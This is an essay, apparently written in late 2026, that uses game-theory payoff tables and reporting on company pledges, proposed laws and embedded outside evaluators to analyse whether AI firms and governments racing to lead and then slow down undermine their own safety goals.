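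Defenders reply that Bob lives if nobody attacks him, whereas a company that holds back may change nothing. They add that countries keep nuclear weapons because others have them, and few people think a country should always disarm alone. This is a reasonable answer to the demand that every company follow the rule whatever the others do. It doesn't address the critics' point about self-serving estimates, so an outside judgment of how careful each company is would be very valuable.

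### Staying in without trying to win

Even if the replacement argument shows that Anthropic shouldn't stop frontier work on its own, it supports only taking part over leaving. The lead-then-slow plan also calls for getting ahead. A company could instead stay close behind the leader, with models good enough for research and a business strong enough to give it influence.

The numbers below are made up, like the others. In this scenario, a careful company's example lowers its rivals' risk by 3 points if the company follows the leaders closely and by 4 if it tries to lead. The second figure is higher because Amodei says leading gives the example more force. But trying to lead also adds 6 points of risk for everyone, while following adds only 1.

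| What the careful company does | Its chance of being first | Risk if it wins | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0 | – | 30% | 30% |
| Stays close behind | 20% | 16% | 28% | 25.6% |
| Tries to lead | 40% | 21% | 32% | 27.6% |

With these numbers, leaving is the worst choice, so the replacement argument is sound, but trying to lead is still worse than following. Trying to lead becomes the best choice only if it adds less than 4 points of risk. It could easily be the best choice with different numbers, for example if a company in second place had almost no influence. But defenders have to argue for those numbers separately, and they usually argue only that leaving would be bad.

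The more rivals copy the careful company, the less it gains by beating them. Suppose the careful company's own risk is 15 percent. If its example brought its rivals' risk down from 30 percent to 20, its winning would lower the risk by 5 points instead of 15. So Amodei's two main reasons for being at the frontier partly conflict. A company that believed strongly in its own example could let somebody else release the more capable model first, as Anthropic did when it held back its first Claude.

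## Whether states that race in order to slow down defeat their own purpose

In the national version of the lead-then-slow plan, the United States speeds up now so that it will be far enough ahead of China to slow down near the dangerous threshold. Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his advice to keep a healthy lead, so that the United States could "cash in" parts of it for extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. From that position of strength, the United States would then oversee the building of an international safety regime.

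Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. Amodei has a similar worry. In 2024 he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024), and in 2026 he still gave the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian powers as a reason to keep building it.

A government that plans to lead in AI first and slow down later wants its lead both to make AI safe and to beat a rival. The more it fears the rival, the less of its lead it will want to give up for safety. Critics add that China can see America racing and will race too, which leaves America with a smaller lead than it sought.

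### Two different games

Advocates of racing often treat AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both countries would prefer that neither raced, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does, and a country that holds back alone loses.

Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. A hunter who expects the other to leave to chase a hare should do the same, but one who expects the other to stay should stay too, without anyone having to force him.

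Carlsmith illustrates this with a race between two countries, here called America and China. In the example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if America builds superintelligence and China doesn't, 60 percent if China builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

To compare the options, we also need to know how much America values the worlds in which people survive. Suppose it gives 100 points to a world it leads, 40 to a world China leads, 70 to a shared one and 0 to extinction. If both countries race, each has an even chance of being first.

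| | China waits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America waits | 63 | 16 |
| America races | 50 | 33 |

America should make the same choice as China. If China races, America gets 33 by racing and 16 by waiting. If China waits, America gets 63 by waiting and 50 by racing.

Whether racing defeats its own purpose depends on how bad it would be to live in a world led by the rival. Suppose a shared world is worth the average of an American-led world and a Chinese-led one. If China is willing to wait, America should wait too only if it gives a Chinese-led world more than about 11 points. A government that considers Chinese supremacy as bad as extinction is in a prisoner's dilemma after all. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn about this attitude and compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think like that might accept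 a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

The table may also overstate the payoff from racing, because it assumes that only the first system matters. If both countries built a system and the two could fail independently, humanity would survive only 20 percent of the time. Racing against a racing China would then be worth 14 points to America, slightly less than the 16 it would get by waiting, so America should wait whatever China does. Carlsmith mentions this possibility too, though he doesn't claim that the real game favors slowing down.

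### How much trust is enough?

In a stag hunt, a country should wait only if it is confident enough that its rival will wait too. With the numbers above, America should wait if it thinks China is more than 57 percent likely to wait.

Other payoffs give very different answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind and change its payoffs in three steps. They lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, then lower the value of racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They then raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation would make AI safer and could reduce the risk of war. They ask readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously, so the percentages in the last column, which follow from the payoffs, are only illustrations.

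| Payoffs | Both wait | Race alone | Both race | Wait alone | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's risks, with the values above | 63 | 50 | 33 | 16 | 57% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, at the start | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, at the end | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first step doesn't resolve the dilemma, because a government can agree that a mutual race would be terrible and still race if it would rather race alone than wait together. To change its mind, critics have to show that racing alone is worse than waiting together. Carlsmith's example does this directly by assuming that even a lone racer has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do it partly by assuming that cooperation would work, which many advocates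 of racing doubt.

Cooperation requires the least trust under Katzke and Futerman's numbers, because they give a country that races alone only 2 points out of 10. They conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make cooperation possible. That's correct for their numbers, but it wouldn't reassure a government that thought racing alone was worth 8 or 9.

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, thinks people are too quick to imagine coordination as a prisoner's dilemma. She points out that people around the world eat hardly any sand, without needing a treaty, because eating sand is in almost nobody's interest. Similarly, if building superintelligence would almost certainly kill its makers, governments would only need to understand this to avoid building it. Her comparison works less well if the risk is Carlsmith's 50 percent, because a government might accept that risk for an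 even chance of ruling the world.

### Declaring a race

A country that fears a race can start one by declaring that it is already under way. For example, if Washington and Beijing are each 70 percent sure that the other will wait, both wait on the first table's numbers. If Washington then declares that it is in a race and must win, and Beijing's confidence drops to 40 percent, Beijing starts racing, which gives Washington good reason to race as well. American officials can then say they were right about China all along, even though their own declaration led China to race.

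Carlsmith warns that such prophecies can be self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, connect this to the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state's defensive measures look like a threat to another. Each round of investment by one side then gives the other more evidence that the race is real.

Whether America has already defeated its own purpose by racing depends on what China was doing before. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think the two countries were racing yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models' weights. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that China was racing to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United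 States had almost entirely constructed the story of China racing, and note that much of the lobbying came from technology companies.

Some evidence suggests that China may already be racing. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment. Alibaba's ambitions aren't the Chinese government's, but American companies got their own government involved in the subject, and Chinese companies could do the same. Beijing is also secretive, so its public statements are weak evidence of its plans. Still, if Beijing hasn't decided to race, American talk of a race might lead it to do so.

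### What a wide lead provokes

Katzke and Futerman argue from assumptions that advocates of racing share. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival. They ask what would follow from these assumptions, without defending them.

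If the assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centers, to stop an American project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America might avoid this and see a problem with each. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and America would have nobody to beat. America might try to hide its project, but a rival could watch its electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

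This is a serious problem for the national version of the plan, which needs a wide lead when the prize is near. Spying creates a similar problem, because the lead disappears if China can steal American models, and China is more tempted to attack if it can't. A leader that slowed down at the threshold would also give China several more months to decide whether to attack, unless China could see that the leader had really stopped.

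Rendall and colleagues are less sure that there would be a war. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. But they think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between America and China. They think an AI race would add to the tension and make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war.

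Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would probably require a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. AI would also be hardest to control during such a jump. The plan to lead first and slow down later might still work if America stopped just before the jump, but racing leaves less time to develop tests that could detect that the jump was near.

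Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much safety work consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a country that can't stop if it is. If racing doubles the speed of progress, it also halves the time for studying each generation of models. They add that even if people solved alignment, they would still have to prevent misuse, avoid a war and change their laws, and that faster AI does little to speed up lawmaking.

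Even if America won the race, it might not protect what it was racing to defend. The few people in control of a superintelligence strong enough to overpower China could probably overpower other Americans too. Katzke and Futerman think a race makes this danger worse, because the government would develop the system quickly and in secret.

### A race without a finish line

Advocates could respond that superintelligence won't be so decisive, so China would have less reason to attack. But that would also weaken their case for racing. Arbel and Tokson think the AI race, unlike the race to the moon, has no finish line. A country could win for good only by conquering its competitor, disabling it or threatening it into permanent submission. They point out that DeepSeek released a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model within four months.

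They concede that some leads last much longer. Other countries have spent decades trying to match the best stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. But those leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI researchers publish papers and change jobs, and AI companies sell access to their models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may require a lead of many AI generations, not just one. America's lead of roughly seven months might then be long enough for some safety work but far too short for dominance. Defenders could still argue for a more modest plan, in which America gives up on dominance and seeks only time to be careful. That plan would frighten China less, but America would have to convince China that it was sincere, and its leaders would have to stop talking about dominance.

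### When a leader would pause alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the national version some support with a model of self-interest. In the model, a leading country and a country behind it each choose whether to race or pause. If a country that races wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses moves more slowly but can still win, and does so safely.

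Each country's choice depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. The table gives some results from the paper's formulas, assuming that the winner takes everything and the stronger country is quite likely to win. A value of 2 means that the country will pause only if a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as a safe victory would be good.

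| Decision | Evenly matched countries | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the other pauses | 1.6 | Always |
| Leader pauses even if the other races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Country behind pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Country behind pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

A lead can give a self-interested country a reason to be careful. If two countries are evenly matched and think a catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, both race. If they think it is twice as bad, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. But if one has a big enough lead, then with the same stakes it pauses even though the other keeps racing. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent and the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 percent.

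The same lead makes the other country less willing to pause. It won't match the leader's pause until a catastrophe is 3.6 times as bad as victory is good, compared with 1.6 times when the two countries are level. If both pause, the trailing country has only a 12 percent chance of winning, but it can raise that to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. This counts against Aschenbrenner's hope that a clear American lead would bring China to accept a deal.

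America could try to persuade China to pause by offering to share the benefits. If the loser could expect half the value of winning, the country behind would pause once a catastrophe was about 1.3 times as bad as victory was good. But China would have to believe that America would still share after winning, when it would have little reason to keep its promise. An AI company that promises to stop likewise has little reason to do so once it has the benefits. A threat might work better than an offer, although America's atomic monopoly after 1945 didn't get the Soviet Union to accept international control.

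The model also starts with one country already ahead, so it leaves out the risk and lost time involved in gaining the lead. Two countries that begin close together would have to race through the stage where both are most tempted to cut corners. The game also ends when one country builds superintelligence, although the loser might still build its own. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and say that a more realistic model would let the countries change their choices over time.

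Leonard Dung helped write this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper on the triple risk. Two of this paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. So the papers don't independently confirm one another. Someone who rejects their shared assumptions about risk could reject several of their conclusions at once, though the overlap doesn't make the arguments worse.

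### A rival that doesn't see the danger

Everything so far assumes that both governments take the danger seriously. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't may race no matter what the other does, and may not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

For example, suppose China thought the risk of extinction was 2 percent whether anyone raced or not. If it valued the outcomes as America did above, racing alone would be worth 98 points to it, while waiting together and racing together would each be worth about 69. China would then see no benefit in mutual restraint. America would be back in the right-hand column of the first table, where racing is worth 33 and waiting 16.

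Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and they're probably right. But given Carlsmith's risks and the values above, America should race even if it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that China will. Critics of racing therefore have to show that America can change China's mind, or that China is likely to wait anyway.

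A government skeptical of the danger would also be harder to police. Katzke and Futerman expect little cheating because in a stag hunt a country cheats only when it fears that the other side is cheating. Inspections then only need to reassure each side, and the huge data centers that a superintelligence project would need are hard to hide. They concede that hiding a project could become easier if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with much less computing power. A skeptical government would have a different reason to cheat, since it would expect to gain by it. Inspectors would then have to catch the cheating early enough for the other country to respond.

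Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite an executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in October 2023, a declaration on the risks by 28 countries the next month, and the safety institutes that followed. But according to Arbel and Tokson, Donald Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts on returning to office. So the government whose lead the plan depends on became less cautious, at least for a time, while its companies' models became more capable.

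### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government has committed to leading in AI much more clearly than to slowing down later. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the country was in a race for global dominance. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's concern that pausing for safety could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese AI. They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said the risks of moving too slowly with military AI outweighed those of imperfect alignment.

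President Trump took the same position in September 2026, after Amodei had called for pacing. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America would stay ahead of China. In the model of self-interest, both countries are keener to race if the winner takes the whole prize. If the loser could expect to keep 30 percent of the value, a catastrophe would have to be only about half as bad for evenly matched countries to be willing to pause together. Later that month, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026).

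Aschenbrenner assumed that America would want a safety regime once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also note that it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is an odd policy for a country trying to stay ahead of China. America is therefore giving China reasons to race and selling it chips that would help it do so, and it hasn't said that it would use its own lead to slow down.

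A later American government could still slow AI development. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and Trump's remarks don't bind his successors. But China can't safely base its plans on the assumption that a future president will slow down.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing called it simply an AI dialogue. A defender of the plan could say that America's lead made China willing to talk, and a critic could say that China was never determined to race. The announcement is consistent with both explanations, and agreeing to talk isn't the same as agreeing to slow down. Talks can help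 in a stag hunt by making each side more confident that the other will wait, but China becomes less confident when an American president says his country won't slow down.

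## Whether offering to slow down together answers the charge

By late 2026 many AI developers were unwilling to stop alone but wanted everyone made to slow down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained why when he signed an open letter in July. He wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so survival depends on coordinating a slowdown.

Offering to slow down together differs from planning to lead first and slow down later, and the charge doesn't automatically apply to it. But a company can make the offer and keep racing while it waits for an answer.

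### What the developers offered

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a mechanism that would let developers around the world pause together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic wanted the option to exist but didn't ask anyone to use it yet.

The open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," came out in late July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter says every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The first 1,224 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed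 the letter. By an early count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

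On November 30 he turned to legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their release, training or internal use.
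3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors, except for safety work.
5. Regulators could block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. The essay suggests no values for these levels.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal later that day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman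 Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to the article.

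These statements commit their authors to very little if nobody else acts.

| Statement | Who else has to act | What the author does anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Governments and developers worldwide | Nothing specific |
| Employees' letter, July | The US government, then other countries | Nothing |
| Amodei, September | Other companies, democratic governments, then authoritarian ones | Takes in embedded evaluators |
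| Amodei, November | US lawmakers | Delays one model and tries a 14-day wait, as experiments |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Other frontier companies | Publishes its perplexity figures |

### How an offer differs from a promise

A company needs a lead if it plans to slow down later without being overtaken. But any company can offer to slow down if everyone else does, even one that is in fifth place or has just been overtaken, so the offer gives nobody a reason to race for first place.

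Other people can also act on an offer now. Outsiders have to wait to see whether a company keeps a promise to stop at the dangerous threshold, but if it says it would accept a legal speed limit, Congress can write one and rivals can say whether they would accept it too. If the company then lobbies against the bill, it shows before anyone reaches the threshold that it didn't mean the offer.

A joint slowdown also makes it easier for a developer to keep its promise. In the earlier example, the developer broke its promise because it would have lost 30 points by stopping, mostly in customers and lead, and only 10 by continuing. If its rivals have to stop as well, it might lose only 5 points by stopping, and it would then prefer to stop.

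A company that agreed to slow down might still cheat. Suppose it could win 20 points' worth of business by secretly carrying on while the others stood still. Subtracting 10 for the danger would leave it 10 points up instead of 5 down. To prevent this, inspectors would have to be sure of catching it, and the penalty would have to be more than 15 points. The companies can manage with weaker enforcement only if they are in something like a stag hunt, where nobody wants to race against a rival who is waiting.

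But the offer doesn't restrain the company before anyone accepts it. A company that used to say it would slow down once it was far enough ahead can now say it would slow down if the others did too. It can use either statement to justify racing until the condition is met.

### What it costs to make the offer

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) similarly suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the backing of a new organization, to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year. More than three years later there was no such limit, and OpenAI had gone on building more capable models. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also talked about coordinating a conditional pause or slowdown, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #152*.

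These offers may have been sincere, but an insincere company would make them too. Suppose such a company would lose 100 points from slower growth in a joint slowdown, and it thinks there is a 2 percent chance of one. Its expected loss from making the offer is 2 points. If talking about restraint gains it 5 points of goodwill from recruits and lawmakers, it will make the offer. If the chance of a slowdown rises to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to 20 points, and the company will probably go quiet or add conditions. Companies' behavior when an agreement is close is therefore much better evidence of their sincerity than offers made when one is unlikely.

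The offers also differ in how likely their conditions are to be met. The employees' letter requires international cooperation, and OpenAI's proposal requires agreement among fierce competitors. Amodei's November proposal requires an American law but doesn't wait for China, so he is the most likely to have to give something up. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help such a law pass, although President Trump has rejected slowing down and could veto it.

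David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, suggested a quicker way for the companies to prove they mean it, which was simply to agree not to build superintelligence. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman in a September 13 post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He said their two companies had a duopoly and should stop pretending to need permission.

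The companies have two replies. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which is why Amodei wants the government to mediate or at least enable talks between them. OpenAI adds that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost." The antitrust problem is a good reason to avoid a private pact, but it doesn't stop either company from slowing down on its own. Sacks also exaggerated the duopoly. Two months later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon outscored both companies' models on some independent tests, so a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI would have left out a rival that could overtake them.

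### Racing in the meantime

Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month it announced its training delay. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had kept releasing frontier models since September, and that they explained this by saying they meant to slow their work rather than stop it.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a longer list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, drawn up by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. It includes a team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary. They are ordinary for a company trying to win, but a company that expected everyone to slow down soon would presumably want fewer chips, unless it planned to use many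 of them for safety work or serving customers.

Calvin also cites Anthropic's comment, made after the White House accord in September, that "you can't do safety from second place." If the company believes this, its offer to slow down together hasn't replaced its plan to lead first. Amodei's November essay is less absolute on this point.

A defender could compare Anthropic to a rich man who campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. He isn't a hypocrite for paying only what he owes until the law changes, because his money alone would hardly affect the budget. But keeping his money doesn't make his neighbors earn more or give them less time to pass the law. A frontier company that keeps racing pushes its rivals to hurry and brings the dangerous threshold closer, which leaves less time for anyone to accept its offer to slow down together.

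Some critics think the offers are too weak even if everyone accepts them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. In response to Amodei's essay, Democratic congressman Greg Casar wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He was promoting a bill he has written with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI.

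### Who would gain from the rules

Other critics suspect that the rules would mainly protect the companies proposing them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, while a startup can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that pacing would create a cartel of established companies.

Anthropic's share listing in November gave the critics more to cite. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, writes that the company didn't reach a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion just by out-innovating its rivals. He accuses it of seeking restrictions that could hurt competitors and of casting suspicion on open-weight models, which threaten its business of selling access to closed ones.

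Anthropic has tried to keep small companies out of its proposals. The framework it published in June sets thresholds that no ordinary startup comes near. It covers only developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

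The complaint is stronger for companies just above the line. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 10% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million but only 0.1% from one earning $50 billion. The complaint is weaker for Meta, which Townhall names as the most exposed competitor, because Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and can afford auditors. Open-weight developers have a particular problem because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if a regulator objects. Regulators would therefore have to be stricter with open-weight models before release, which might be right even though it would help Anthropic commercially.

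Unlike the audits, the speed limit would slow leading companies more than those far behind. Suppose Anthropic trained a much more capable model every three months. With a 60-day wait each time, its capabilities researchers would have to use an older model for about two-thirds of the year, and with a 90-day wait, for nearly all of it. Rivals far enough behind would have no such models to wait for, so they could catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its position would ask for the audits and leave out the speed limit, unless it was sure the limit would never become law.

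Amodei has also answered Townhall's complaint in September that his first essay said nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more damage. In November he wrote that obeying AI regulations shouldn't excuse a company from paying for harm caused by its negligence, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* accepts that regulations often help incumbents, and recalls that Facebook's past request for regulation felt calculated. It still considers Anthropic sincere because of the company's long record of worrying about AI. It also thinks that supporting regulation helps Anthropic recruit the best researchers. A company can sincerely support a rule that benefits it, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that the company is lying or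 that the rule is bad.

### How much the evaluators can see

Any joint slowdown needs people who can check that companies are keeping to it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 18, 2026), from more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, sets out what these people would need. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk staff, full editorial control, and direct contact with the board. Evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company, and their funding should continue even if their report is unflattering.

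Anthropic gives METR, an outside evaluator, fairly broad access and freedom to publish. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much less freedom and needs approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and both had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

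OpenAI has given less than it promised. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but says the terms fall short of the pledge. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish anything they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

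The companies reply that they have trade secrets to protect. That's reasonable, since a rival could learn a lot from a detailed account of how OpenAI trains its models. But the same details can matter for judging whether a model is dangerous, and the company has an interest in calling an embarrassing fact a secret.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky co-founded. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, is Accenture's AI business, and The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. If so, this seems to break the Forum's rule against other significant business.

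METR's ties haven't kept it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. METR was disputing the argument, not claiming that the risk was high. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

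Even an honest evaluator with full access may change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely influence companies' decisions.

### A pause that included everyone

Anyone who says "we can't stop alone" should answer Mowshowitz's question about a pause that included everyone, because otherwise nobody knows what they would do if others stopped too.

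Such a pause would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not his other reasons for continuing, which are AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even then, and wants him to say so.

If that is Amodei's view, he is offering a joint slowdown but not a joint stop. This is a respectable position for someone who thinks a moderate slowdown is enough. But then rivals aren't the reason Anthropic doesn't want to stop, and it shouldn't use them as an excuse. It would also be unclear when Anthropic would want anyone to use the pause mechanism it asked for in June.

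OpenAI has come closer to answering the charge by saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. But it hasn't said what evidence would convince it that it was about to surrender that control.

### Four tests, applied to Anthropic

An offer to slow down together is weak evidence of sincerity, because insincere companies would make it too. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 95 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of insincere ones would make the offer, hearing it raises the chance that the company is sincere only to 54 percent. If half of sincere companies but only a tenth of insincere ones would make a particular sacrifice, seeing the company make it raises the chance to 83 percent. Outsiders can check for four such sacrifices, and Anthropic has published enough to apply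 these checks to it.

One test is whether the company states in advance what would make it slow down. Anthropic does badly on this test. It says it will extend its training delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January, but it decides what is good enough. Its 14-day wait has a definite length, but Anthropic judges which models advance the frontier and can end the experiment. Its proposed law leaves the capability thresholds to an agency. The company had more definite triggers in 2023 but gave them up, so to pass it would have to publish new ones with numbers.

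Another test is whether someone outside the company judges it. METR can see a lot, publish its criticism and complain about redactions. It has also continued to review Anthropic's risk reports, and lists reviews on October 20 and November 5. But it can't delay a model, and six people can't follow everything at a company of several thousand. I'd say Anthropic half passes this test, which is more than any company could have claimed a year earlier.

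The sacrifices Anthropic has already made are its best answer to the charge. Amodei's examples include delaying its Mythos model, filtering very aggressively for biological dangers, clashing with the Pentagon, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot, but thinks other considerations forced it to in several cases. Only some of the examples concern slowing down. Giving away stock shows that Anthropic will give up money, but not that it will give up its place in the race. Sacks would add that careful AI companies avoid lawsuits and please their customers, so Anthropic may recover part of what it loses even when it delays a model.

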